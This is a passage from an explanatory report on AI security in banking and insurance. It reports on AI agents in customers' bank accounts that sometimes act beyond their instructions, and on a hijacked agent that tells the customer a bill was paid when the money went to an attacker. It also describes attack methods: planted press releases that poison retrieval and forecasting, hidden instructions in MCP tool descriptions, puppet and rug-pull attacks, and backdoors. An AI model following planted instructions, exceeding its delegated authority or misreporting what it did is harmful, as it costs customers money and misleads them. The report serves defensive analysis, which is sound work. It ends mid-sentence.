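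The main agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, though false facts still worked on larger ones, including GPT-5. Any change of decision counted as a success, even a switch from buying to holding. The test measured the agent's trades but not their effect on prices. A successful attack made the agent commit about $16,000, far too little to move a large company's share price. To profit, an attacker would need thousands of agents that read the same story, or a share that few people trade.

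Other tests found smaller effects. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. In *TradeTrap* (2025), fake news erased much of the advantage that an agent choosing its own steps had gained from real news, while the results of an agent with a fixed sequence of steps stayed close to normal.

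Research agents that search widely can be more exposed to poisoning than simple ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, had a model write one false article for each forecasting question and added it to an archive of real news. They tested a simple system that searches once, along with copies of two leading forecasting systems that search many times and combine several forecasts. The table shows the share of runs that found the article, and the share of forecasts opposing the article that switched to its side.

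| System | Stocks: found the article | Stocks: forecasts reversed | Economic releases: found the article | Economic releases: forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17% | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% | 33% | 89% | 46% |
| Grok system | 90% | 41% | 83% | 57% |

When Zhang and Stadie put the article directly in front of the single-search system, it reversed between 74% and 82% of opposing stock forecasts, depending on the model. A genuine article in the same position had about a third of the effect. The single-search system reversed more stock forecasts than its 17% discovery rate seems to explain, so some of the reversals were probably ordinary variation between runs. The researchers also placed the articles in the archive themselves, which a real attacker would have to find a way to do, but they point out that news search services include paid press releases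 and little-known outlets.

Insurers also depend on data feeds, such as repair prices and competitors' premiums. An attacker may be able to poison a model's outputs without changing any numbers in these feeds. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which changing only how market data was presented shifted the prices that AI agents set.

### Output on its way to the next system

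After the claims agent proposes a payment of €800, other software records it in the claims ledger. Someone who can change that software, or the queue where proposals wait, can alter the amount or the bank account without tampering with the model. The likely attackers are employees, contractors and intruders already inside the network.

This is an old kind of fraud, but when a model is involved, staff may blame it for the wrong payment because they expect AI to make mistakes. The firm can check by comparing the model's logged output with the ledger entry, provided the same person can't edit both. Published tests on AI systems concentrate on the earlier stages.

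### One false figure in a credit memo

Poisoned information can outlast its source because banks copy figures from one document to the next. Suppose the owner of a haulage company wants a loan. The company owes €10 million and earns €2 million a year, so its debt is five times its earnings. The bank normally lends only up to four times earnings.

1. **The planted document.** The owner pays a press-release service to publish a report that the company has just repaid €3 million. The bank's news store collects it automatically.
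2. **The credit memo.** The bank's assistant retrieves five passages about the company. The press release is more recent than the accounts, so the assistant puts the debt at €7 million, or 3.5 times earnings.
3. **The decision.** A loan officer reads a clear memo with a ratio below the limit and approves the loan.
4. **The record.** The loan system stores the ratio as 3.5, with no link to the press release.
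5. **The next review.** A year later, the assistant retrieves the old memo along with the press release. The false figure now appears to have two sources, and one of them is the bank.
6. **The training data.** The bank later trains a credit model on its past loans. If the company has defaulted, the example makes honest borrowers with a ratio of 3.5 look riskier than they are. If it is still paying, the bank has a false example of a safe loan.

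Deleting the press release after the third step wouldn't correct the memo, the loan or the stored ratio. The bank would have to find every record that used the figure. One loan with this error among tens of thousands would hardly change the new credit model, but many could. The 250-document result doesn't apply directly here, because ordinary loans contradict the erroneous ones, whereas the clean text in that study probably never contained the trigger phrase.

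Mao and colleagues identify twelve routes by which a failure in one part of a financial agent, such as its reasoning or tools, can cause harm elsewhere, such as in payments, markets or legal compliance. They mark some as more speculative because few studies demonstrate them directly.

### Telling poisoning from plain error

An auditor might later discover that the haulage company never repaid the €3 million. The model may have invented the repayment or confused two companies. A journalist may have made an honest mistake, or somebody may have planted the report. The memo would look the same in each case, with the wrong figure stated without qualification.

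If the bank saved the context window, the auditor can see whether the false figure was in the retrieved text. If it wasn't, the model probably made it up. Otherwise, the auditor can ask the assistant the same question with and without the suspect document, several times each because answers vary. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, used a similar comparison to test defences against poisoned stores and found that a defence could itself introduce the attacker's wrong answer. An answer that exactly matches what an attacker wanted therefore doesn't prove that the poison caused it.

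The comparison can show that a document changed the answer, but not why the document was false, because a typing error and a deliberate lie can produce the same words. To establish intent, investigators need other evidence, such as who published the document, who paid for it, who gained from it and whether similar documents appeared at the same time.

Many systems may not keep enough information for even the first check. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that studies in which researchers manipulated a trading agent's data didn't record which inputs each decision used and where they came from. The survey names only one system that logs the path from evidence to trade. Those are research projects, and a bank may keep better records.

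Monitoring accuracy may not reveal the attack either. In the tests by Zhang and Stadie, the attacker influenced the forecasts, but average accuracy barely changed because the attacker's chosen direction sometimes turned out to be right. Asking the model to identify the false articles was little use, since it labelled them as fabricated but did the same to nearly half of the genuine ones.

A backdoor is even harder to investigate. The poisoned documents were in the training data, perhaps years earlier, so they don't appear in any log of the context window. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger would see an ordinary question followed by a strange answer, just as with a model error.

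## What risks come with third-party models and APIs?

A bank may know little about the model that answers its customers, because other companies usually train it, run it and write much of the software around it. An attacker who breaks into one of these suppliers may be able to reach many banks at once. A supplier can also cause problems for a bank without an attack, by replacing a model or going offline.

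### The companies behind one answer

Take the customer who asks the assistant in her bank's app why her balance is low, and suppose the bank bought the assistant instead of building it. Her question travels roughly like this:

1. The app passes the question to the software vendor's program, which adds the system prompt and works out which records the model needs.
2. Connectors, small programs that link the assistant to other systems, fetch her recent transactions. Each connector presents an access token, a string of characters that proves it has permission.
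3. A data supplier's service turns the merchant codes in those transactions into recognisable shop names.
4. The vendor's program sends the whole context window to the model through an API. One company developed the model, and another may own the data centre where it runs.
5. The answer comes back the same way, and the app displays it.

| Supplier | What it provides | Failures it can add |
|---|---|---|
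| Model developer | The model and its updates | Prompts kept or exposed, a model changed without notice, one flaw shared by many firms |
| Cloud host | The computers that run the model | An outage, or a break-in that affects many clients |
| Software vendor | The assistant's code and system prompt | New AI features that nobody at the bank approved |
| Connectors and tool servers | Access to records and payments | Stolen tokens, malicious or altered tool descriptions |
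| Data suppliers | Shop names, repair prices, news | False data |

An assistant that needs five suppliers to work at once is less reliable than any one of them. If each supplier works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work at once about 99.5% of the time (0.999^5). Each supplier is down for about nine hours a year, while the assistant is down for about 44.

The chain can also grow without the bank buying anything. Suppose the vendor of a bank's existing document archive adds a button that summarises files. Customers' documents may now go to a model developer that the bank has never assessed. White text hidden in an old PDF had no effect while the archive only stored the file, but now a model reads it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes large international banks that check vendors' release notes for AI features the banks haven't approved.

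### Data and tokens outside the bank

A model needs a customer's transactions to explain a low balance, so a bank that uses a model through a provider's API sends those transactions to the provider. The FSB warns that providers could use such data for purposes the bank never authorised, and that their systems may accidentally disclose confidential data.

The damage from a break-in at the provider depends partly on how long the provider keeps prompts. If an assistant handles 40,000 conversations a day and the provider stores each one for 30 days, an intruder could find 1.2 million conversations, compared with 40,000 if the provider deletes them after a day. A contract that shortens storage greatly reduces the loss from a break-in, though it doesn't prevent one.

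A stolen API key can run up a bank's bill, but a stolen connector token can be worse because it may open the bank's own records. The token replaces a login, so the thief may face no password or second check, and the requests look like the connector's usual ones. A thief can do little with a token that covers only the logged-in customer's recent transactions, but can reach every customer's records if the vendor asked for that much access because it was easier to set up. Tokens that expire quickly also limit the damage by giving the thief less time to use them.

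### Two supplier breaches in 2026

In November 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard disclosed incidents at outside suppliers. *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard Cite Third-Party Incidents Amid Data Leak* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an extortion group called N0n had leaked data allegedly tied to the companies' customers. According to *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard Say Third-Party Vendors Targeted in Cyberattack* (Claims Journal, 2026), JPMorgan said the attackers had targeted its third-party service providers.

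The leak included personal information about thousands of JPMorgan customers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard say fell victim to supplier hack*. The bank believed the attackers had reached marketing data held by its vendors, possibly including names and email addresses. Nothing in this description suggests that AI was the cause. But a supplier that stored conversations with an AI assistant would hold balances and complaints as well as email addresses, so a similar break-in could do more harm.

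*IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI* (Vigna, September 2026) describes the theft of 153 million driving licences from IDScan, which checks identity documents. Vigna is concerned that a small number of vendors serve an entire industry. The headline's mention of AI isn't evidence that AI caused the theft. Copies of genuine licences could still help fraudsters pass identity checks, including at banks that never dealt with IDScan.

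### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

Attacks through an agent's tools are more specific to AI, and most of the evidence on them comes from tests. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server offers the agent one or more tools, each with a written description of what it does. The model reads these descriptions to plan its work, so whoever writes a description can put text into the model's context window.

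*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to exploit this, including tool poisoning and puppet attacks. In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or results. The person who approves the tool may see only a short, harmless version of the description, while the model reads all of it. In a puppet attack, a malicious tool's description changes how the agent uses a trusted tool from another server, for example by redirecting every transfer to the attacker. Inspecting the trusted tool would not reveal the attack, because the tool itself is unchanged.

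In a "rug pull", the server works as expected until people trust it, and then its owner alters it. Two common ways of starting an MCP server involve downloading a fresh copy each time, so users can get the altered version without choosing to install it. In the remaining attack, the server directs the agent to a harmful external service.

Song and colleagues tested three stages of such an attack. They first submitted a server to three websites that list MCP servers, and all three accepted it. For ethical reasons, the server was harmless and clearly documented as such, so its acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems. They then asked 20 people to choose from 12 servers, four of them malicious. The participants struggled to identify the malicious ones, though a bank would presumably give this job to specialists.

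They made 30 attempts with each type of attack except the rug pull, which works like the others once the owner has altered the server. About 66% of attempts succeeded on average against five leading models of the time. The models typically refused less than 23% of the time.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) compares agents that use MCP with agents connected to their tools in other ways, to test whether MCP itself increases the risk.

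| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a resource the agent reads | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Server sends requests to the agent's own model | Not possible | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

The largest increase came from attacks that spread between servers, because MCP doesn't isolate servers from each other. The fourth attack uses an MCP feature called sampling, which lets a server ask the agent's model to generate text. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so the percentages are probably too high for a system a bank would buy today. But a better model wouldn't fix the lack of isolation, which is a weakness of the protocol.

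Researchers have proposed many defences, but *MCP-DPT* (2026), a review of the field, finds that each usually covers one part of the system and leaves much of the rest exposed. Attackers may also replace a tool or tamper with its version in the registry. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) includes tools whose behaviour changes between versions, and few of the earlier benchmarks in its comparison seem to have tested this.

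The client, the program between the model and the MCP server, can block some attacks. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tests, for example, whether clients stop a poisoned tool from getting the agent to read private files. A bank can also approve each server itself, store a copy of every tool description, and block any tool whose description changes until someone has reviewed it. This would catch an altered description, but not a change to the tool's code that leaves the description the same. To guard against such code changes, the bank has to keep the server on one version and run a copy it has checked.

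### Tests from March, a model from April

Models can change after approval too. The FSB warns that providers may replace the model underneath a product without adequate notice.

Suppose an insurer tests a claims assistant in March on 500 claim files that contain hidden instructions. The assistant follows the instructions in five files, or 1%, and the insurer accepts this because a handler reviews every large payment. In April the vendor replaces the model but keeps the product's name, screens and price. The new model reads invoices more accurately but follows hidden instructions in 4% of files. The insurer's records still show the old model's rate of 1%.

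The new model was better at reading invoices, and the vendor may have believed it was an improvement. But newer models can be worse at resisting attacks, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was in PromptArmor's test.

The insurer can avoid some surprises through version pinning, which means requesting one specific version of the model instead of the latest. It can then test the new version alongside the old one and choose when to switch. But developers eventually retire old versions, and an insurer that waits too long misses security improvements. Pinning covers only the model, so the vendor can still change the system prompt, the filters or how the assistant retrieves documents. An insurer that buys a finished product may have no say in which model it uses.

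Advance notice of a change gives the insurer time to repeat its tests. The contract should require notice for new prompts and filters as well as new models. Even then, a software vendor can't pass on notice of a model change if its own supplier doesn't provide it.

Repeated tests can catch unannounced changes, but only if the tests are large enough. Suppose the insurer reruns 100 of the files every week and investigates if the assistant obeys four or more. If the true rate is still 1%, this causes a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 4%, each weekly test has a 43% chance of missing the change. Using all 500 files and a threshold of 12 would reduce that chance to about 2%. These figures assume that the files are independent, so 500 near-copies of the same attack would be much less useful.

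Even a good test finds the problem only after the model has changed, so the insurer may have to recheck claims it has already paid. The FSB notes that changes to some AI systems can be difficult or impossible to reverse, so the insurer may be unable to return to the old model.

### One flaw at many firms

The FSB (2025) identified three sources of vulnerability in financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers: how much a firm's operations depend on the supplier (criticality), how many firms rely on the same few suppliers (concentration), and how easily a firm could switch (substitutability).

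Switching is hard partly because few banks can build a comparable model. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the same FSB report on the cost of building one and the shortage of talent. The FSB thought firms often had to choose between the leading models and no generative AI.

An outage at a shared supplier can stop many banks' assistants at once. An attack that works on one bank's assistant is also more likely to work on others that use the same model. AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation* adds that shared models can produce correlated errors even when every supplier is working normally. If two lenders use the same model to read company accounts and it misreads a certain kind of debt, the second lender will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

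Buying from two vendors helps only if they don't depend on the same model or cloud host. A bank has to ask its suppliers who their suppliers are and may not get a full answer. Authorities have a similar problem. According to the FSB's full report, they are still at an early stage of monitoring and find it difficult to assess how critical an AI service is.

### When a vendor discloses too little

The FSB's twelfth recommended practice, on third-party AI, comes with a case study of large international banks that had run into two problems. Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, expect any firm using outside AI to face both. One is an information gap, because the bank can't see how the vendor trained the model or uses the bank's data. The other is an accountability gap, because the bank remains answerable for results from a system it didn't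 build. The case study comes from the June 2026 draft. The final version, published in October, added material on third-party risks, according to DIGIT.

The banks in the case study apply the same checks to outside AI as to their own, with extra steps where they have less information. They first ask the vendor to fill in a standard disclosure form, often called an "AI Card", which is more detailed for riskier uses. If the answers are incomplete, they may ask for an outside assessment, run more tests themselves or require the vendor to cover certain losses. They have also updated their contracts to cover data retention, security and notice of changes, and they reassess vendors periodically.

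None of these steps fully replaces knowledge of the system. A vendor that has promised to cover losses can pay for a false claim, but it can't make leaked medical records private again. A certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 gives independent assurance about how a company manages AI, not about how often its model follows hidden instructions. The FSB also notes that the usual documents on a model's abilities and limits aren't written for finance and may not explain how a bank can connect the model safely. Its case study describes what banks do but has no figures on how many failures these practices prevent.

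Restricting the system's use is more dependable because it doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. In another FSB example, an insurer uses a vendor's LLM to help with the first stage of claims processing, although the vendor admits it doesn't fully understand how the model reaches its answers. Only some claims adjusters have access, a qualified person reviews the output before anyone uses it, and none of it goes directly to customers. The insurer will expand the system only after more tests. The FSB advises that a firm may decide not to use a product if it can't reduce the risk enough. Very large customers can also try to change their suppliers' behaviour, as JPMorgan Chase did in an open letter.

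For important uses, firms also need an exit plan, such as a second provider or a return to manual work. Manual work may be harder to resume than expected. The insurer whose AI drafts preliminary assessments would need to have kept enough trained underwriters to write roughly 190 of them by hand each working day. DIGIT lists the loss of staff skills among the risks in the FSB's final report.

Shared-responsibility models are meant to settle in advance which company handles which risk. Banking Dive reports that Michael Hsu, then acting head of the US bank regulator OCC, proposed adapting the approach from cloud computing, where the host and the customer divide security duties. A framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) has separate roles for agent platforms, application developers and data providers. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* compares the AI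 model's provider to a car manufacturer that has to secure the engine.

Such a division helps settle questions like who replaces a stolen token, but responsibility for prompt injection is harder to assign. If the assistant follows a malicious instruction in a payment reference, the developer might have prevented it by training the model better, the software vendor by labelling the reference more clearly, and the bank by giving the assistant fewer tools. The attack could still succeed even if all three had done a reasonable job. They therefore also have to agree in the contract who investigates, who tells customers and who pays. The EU and UK now oversee some critical suppliers directly, but this doesn't remove the bank's own responsibility.

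### Running the model in-house

A bank can avoid some of these problems by running a model on its own computers. This is usually an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for others to download. Prompts then stay inside the bank, and the model changes only when the bank changes it. The service would also keep running if the developer went out of business.

But the bank takes over work that the provider used to do, including securing the computers, keeping enough capacity for busy days and replacing the model when better ones appear. The model may also be easier to attack. Attackers can practise on their own copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, a developer known for open-weight models, also did far worse in PromptArmor's test than the best commercial models.

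A model's published weights don't show how the developer trained it. The FSB notes that "open source" can mean anything from a fully open model to one with published weights or a restrictive licence, and each needs different checks. A bank can compare the downloaded file's digital fingerprint with the developer's to make sure nobody altered the file in transit, but this wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was in the model before its release.

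Self-hosting also covers only one part of the supply chain. A bank that runs its own model but connects it to a third-party MCP server can still receive a poisoned tool description, and its data suppliers can send false prices. Some banks might prefer to rent their main model and keep an open-weight one as a backup. They would have to test the backup as often as the main model, or an outage could force them to use a model whose weaknesses they don't know.

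## What changes when customers' own AI agents log in?

A bank has much less say over an AI agent that a customer installs and gives her password to than over its suppliers, which it can choose and sign contracts with. In October 2026, news reports described such agents inside accounts at large US banks. The reports showed no theft or attack, but a bank has few ways to notice either if an agent's login looks like the customer's own.

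### The October 2026 reports

Mills (2026), in the Axios news article *Scoop*, reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorised outside agents in customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent permission and login details, but the bank hadn't agreed, because most banks require customers to log in themselves. Some banks had also seen agents contact call centres or appear to act without the customer's instructions.

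Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but didn't say which of them had found agents in accounts. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. JPMorgan had also blocked services that let agents move money with shared login details, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026).

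Morgan Stanley said it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Depending on what the bank means by "rogue", this could be true even if customers had given agents access to their accounts. Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that many cases would simply be customers giving a username or password to an agent the bank hadn't vetted.

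The evidence that agents acted on their own is weaker. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and EconoTimes notes that Reuters hadn't confirmed the account. Some of those sources said that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. If an agent moves money into savings at three in the morning, such a bank doesn't know whether the customer asked for this the evening before. Mills didn't report any customer losing money or any criminal taking over an agent.

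Six major banks have warned that AI shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks, Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*. A shopping agent chooses goods and pays for them, often without logging in to a bank. It can use a stored card number at a shop's checkout, so a bank can't stop it by blocking agents from the bank's website. The bank sees a card payment to a shop, but can't tell whether the customer wanted the item or whether hidden text in a product review steered the agent to that shop.

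### A valid login and a page the bank never saw

Suppose a customer asks her agent to pay an electricity bill.

1. She gives the agent her bank username and password. If the bank sends a one-time code, she passes that on too, or the agent reads it from her messages.
2. The agent searches the web for the electricity company's payment details. One of the pages it opens contains hidden instructions to pay an attacker instead.
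3. A minute later, the agent logs in. The bank's software checks the username, password and code, and all three are correct.
4. The agent adds the attacker as a payee, under the electricity company's name, and sends $400.
5. The bank records an ordinary payment by the customer. The agent reports to her that it has paid the bill.

After Blue41's test, bunq could change its own assistant, but the bank in this example does not control the customer's agent. Another company runs the agent, chose its model and has the only copy of the text it read, if a copy exists. The bank may not know which agent logged in. Some models resist hidden instructions far better than others, and customers might use any of them.

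Banks can look for signs of automation, such as very fast typing or a connection from a data centre. But an agent that works inside the customer's own browser uses her computer and internet connection. Password managers also fill in forms instantly, so a bank that blocks every fast login would lock out many customers who don't use an agent.

The attack can also start in the bank's own transaction records, if the customer's agent reads a payment reference written by a stranger. The bank's defences against this attack on its own assistant don't protect the customer's agent. If that agent can also send email, it might leak the customer's balances without making a payment that the bank could stop.

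### A shared password or a limited token

An agent that logs in with the customer's password can do everything the customer can do online, because the bank's software can't tell them apart. With delegated access, the customer logs in on the bank's own page, so the agent never receives the password. The customer then chooses what the agent may do, and the bank gives the agent an access token that covers only those actions.

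| | Shared password | Read-only token | Limited payment token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Everything the customer can do online | See balances and transactions | Make payments of a set kind and size |
| How long it lasts | Until she changes the password | Until it expires or she cancels it | Until it expires or she cancels it |
| What the bank can see | A login that looks like hers | Which agent is asking | Which agent is paying, and under which permission |
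| Damage from a hidden instruction | Loss of money and data, changed contact details | Leaked data | Payments up to the limit, perhaps leaked data |

According to Mills, most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it, and they have long granted it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. Read-only access prevents the false electricity payment, but it does not stop the balances from being leaked.

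Giving an agent a limited access token instead of a password can greatly reduce the possible loss. Suppose the customer has $20,000 in her account and can transfer up to $5,000 a day online. An attacker who controls an agent with her password could empty the account in four days. A token might instead allow payments only to companies she has paid before, up to $300 a month, and expire after three months. The agent could then misdirect at most $900, and the money would go to companies that could return it.

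These limits work because the bank's software enforces them. It rejects any payment above the stored limit, whatever the agent has read. If the customer had only told her agent never to spend more than $300, a hostile page might override that instruction.

A token doesn't stop an attack that stays within the token's limits. If 50,000 customers use the same agent, and each token allows one $150 payment to a new payee, $7.5 million is at risk. Customers may also approve broad permissions because the agent requests them, much as people accept app permissions without reading them. A token also wouldn't limit an agent that phones the call centre and answers the security questions with the customer's details.

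Developers are working on standards for this kind of access. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that includes agent identity checks, spending limits and ways to cancel an agent's permission. It also lets programs treat payments started by agents differently from those started by people, which banks currently find hard to do. Another proposal, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), is meant to work with both traditional payment systems and blockchains. It uses "payment intents", machine-readable descriptions of the payment someone wants.

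A bank could check a payment against such a description and reject one that goes to the wrong company. This would help only if the description came from the customer through a channel the agent couldn't alter, since a hijacked agent could write a description to match its false payment. As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues considered ERC-8004 a draft with limited use and AP2 a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation. Some payment systems for agents were already running, but mostly for digital currencies and online services, so they were little help to someone with an ordinary bank account.

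### Should banks let the agents in?

Banks argue for blocking agents because they have only seconds to decide whether to release a payment, and a customer's agent can look the same as a thief using a stolen login. When a payment goes wrong, the customer will also probably complain to the bank first, even if the fault lies with an agent the bank has never examined. Mills reports that some banks have begun "day after" planning so that they could quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access after a serious incident.

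Customers can reply that the money is theirs, and that they already let accountants, relatives and budgeting apps help manage it. An agent might find an unnecessary fee, move spare cash to a higher-interest account, or pay bills for someone who finds the bank's app hard to use. Bank executives told Mills that customers will want agents and that the industry needs a middle ground.

Agent developers and rival banks also object that a bank that decides which agents may log in could block the ones that threaten its profits and call this security. For example, an agent that moves idle savings to a competitor costs the bank money even when it works perfectly. The bank could also favour its own assistant. The reports don't show that any bank has done either, but outsiders would find it hard to check unless banks published their conditions and applied them to every developer.

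Banks have a strong security argument for blocking agents that use shared passwords, because a password gives an agent far more power than it needs. The argument is weaker for agents that use narrow payment tokens, which reduce the risks the banks describe. A complete ban may also push agents to imitate human behaviour more closely, which would make them harder to detect. But tokens require work from both sides, and a bank that can't yet issue them has good reason to block password sharing in the meantime. The disagreement over payments is harder to resolve, because an agent with read-only access can't pay a bill.

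One model is the EU's second Payment Services Directive. Since 2018, it has required banks to give licensed companies, including those that start payments, access to a customer's payment accounts if the customer agrees. Banks can't require these companies to sign a contract first. An agent's developer could apply for a licence, but an unlicensed agent that uses a customer's password has no right of access under the directive.

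### Who pays for an agent's mistake

In the US, Regulation E covers most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. If someone makes an unauthorised transfer, the customer usually loses at most $50 or $500, depending on how quickly she reports it, and the bank bears the rest. She can lose more if a transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days.

However, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave her card, password or other means of access to the person who made it. The official commentary applies this even when that person exceeds her instructions. If she lends a relative her card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, she bears the loss unless she had already told the bank that he was no longer allowed to use it.

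Regulators wrote this rule for people, and how it applies to software is uncertain. The table shows the likely results for a payment from a US bank account.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss first | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a bill and pays $500 instead of $50 | The customer | Whether the agent counts as a "person" she gave access to, or as her own tool |
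| A hostile web page makes the agent pay a criminal | Unclear | Whether the agent or the criminal made the transfer |
| A thief steals her password from the agent's developer and uses it | The bank, above the customer's $50 or $500 | Whether the bank can recover its loss from the developer |

When the agent misreads the bill, the payment probably counts as authorised under either answer to the legal question. If the agent is the customer's tool, she made the payment herself, and if the agent or its developer is a person she gave access to, she authorised it. Prompt injection is harder to classify. The bank could argue that she gave the agent her password and the agent made the payment. She could argue that the criminal made the payment by controlling the agent, and that she never gave him access.

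A customer who breaks her bank's ban on sharing passwords isn't automatically liable for a stranger's theft. Under the commentary to Regulation E, a bank can't impose a larger loss on a customer because she was careless. A customer who shares her password is therefore better protected against thieves than against the agent she chose. The present rules may also leave banks with fewer of the losses than they fear, which weakens part of their case. Banks would still have to investigate each complaint, and proving what an agent did is expensive without its records.

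Separate rules for credit cards limit a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. A cardholder who gave a shopping agent her card may struggle to argue that its purchases were unauthorised, even if it bought the wrong thing. She might return the goods or claim against the agent's developer, whose terms of service may limit its liability. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services attorneys think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

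The EU directive is clearer about payments started by licensed companies. If such a payment turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, and if the company was responsible, it compensates the bank. But a mistaken payment may still count as authorised in law, so European courts could also have to decide whether a customer authorised a payment made by a hijacked agent.

Tokens would make some of these disputes easier to settle. If the bank's record shows that the customer allowed payments of up to $150 to her electricity company, a $400 payment to someone else means the bank failed to enforce those limits. A $140 payment to the right company for a bill she had already paid would still be the agent's mistake, and she would probably bear the loss.

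### The OCC on outside agents

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, briefly addressed outside agents in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the OCC's term for AI. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the passage is in the part on operational resilience. For riskier or more autonomous uses of AI, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing system, and how it would recover. These plans may cover "external SI agents that interact through bank channels" as well as the bank's own systems.

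The word "may" matters because, as Morrison Foerster points out, the framework creates no enforceable requirements. It can't require a bank to admit or block agents, and it doesn't change who pays for a mistaken transfer. But it does give examiners a reason to ask about agents that the bank neither bought nor built.

If a popular agent began following instructions from a hostile website, the bank would want to suspend that agent in every account without blocking the customers themselves. This would be difficult while agents log in with customers' passwords, because the bank would first have to work out which customers use the agent, and might have to lock them out too. If agents used tokens instead, the bank could cancel all the permissions it had issued to that agent.

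## Why does the security boundary move from the network to the model and the process?

Banks have traditionally kept attackers out by controlling who can connect to their systems. A firewall blocks connections from unapproved addresses, a login checks who is asking, and segmentation divides the network into zones so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next. None of this stops a hostile payment reference, which arrives in a valid transfer and does nothing until the bank's own assistant reads it. Hence the claim that the security boundary has moved. The argument goes like this:

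1. The bank permits the connection that carries the attack.
2. The credentials are valid.
3. The harm lies in the meaning of the text, which network controls don't examine.
4. The bank therefore has to decide what to trust in the model layer, which interprets the text, and in the process layer, where the output takes effect.

The argument that the security boundary moves from the network to the model and the process is mostly right about prompt injection. But a model is a poor place for a boundary, and network controls still prevent some of the damage.

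### No break-in to detect

FINRA explains that traditional cybersecurity tries to prevent unauthorised access, whereas prompt injection misuses access that the firm has already given its AI system. In the bunq test, the attacker made a bank transfer and the customer opened her app, so even a complete record of connections to the bank that day would contain no intruder.

How much an attacker gains depends on how much access the firm has given the AI. According to FINRA, small brokerage firms usually buy a finished product and leave its security to the vendor, which is riskier if the product can also reach the firm's other systems. Large firms connect AI to customer databases and trading systems, so one injection could expose far more. FINRA gives no incident figures, but its point about access follows from how the attack works.

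The network had lost some of its importance as a security boundary before language models arrived. In 2010 John Kindervag, then an analyst at Forrester Research, proposed "zero trust", the principle that a firm shouldn't trust a connection just because it comes from inside its own network. Firms that follow it check each user, device and application instead, which moves the boundary from the network to identity.

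In *Versteckte Anweisung in der Kundenmail* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026), Thomas Boele of Check Point, which sells AI security, argues that banks should check every action an AI agent takes, as well as its login. An ordinary program follows a fixed sequence of steps, but an agent chooses its next tool as it goes along. A login check tells the bank which agent connected, but not whether the agent's later actions have anything to do with its task. Boele wants each check to cover who gave the agent the task, whether the request fits the task and whether the agent needs the data.

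Network monitoring can still catch some attacks that use valid credentials. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, lists token theft separately from the manipulation of an authorised agent. A thief uses the stolen token from somewhere else, so a bank can notice when a connector that always calls from one data centre suddenly calls from another. This check would miss a manipulated agent, because it calls from its usual address.

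### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", which David C applies to language models, is much older than AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

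One user gave the compiler the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the overwrite and the billing records were lost.

The compiler acted for both Tymshare and the user, with permissions from each, but its requests to the operating system did not show whose permission it was using. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but users sometimes had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a list of forbidden names would need updating with every new sensitive file. He preferred a "capability", which identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file without already having it.

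*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition for AI agents. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of someone who asks and something they may access. An agent acts as a confused deputy when

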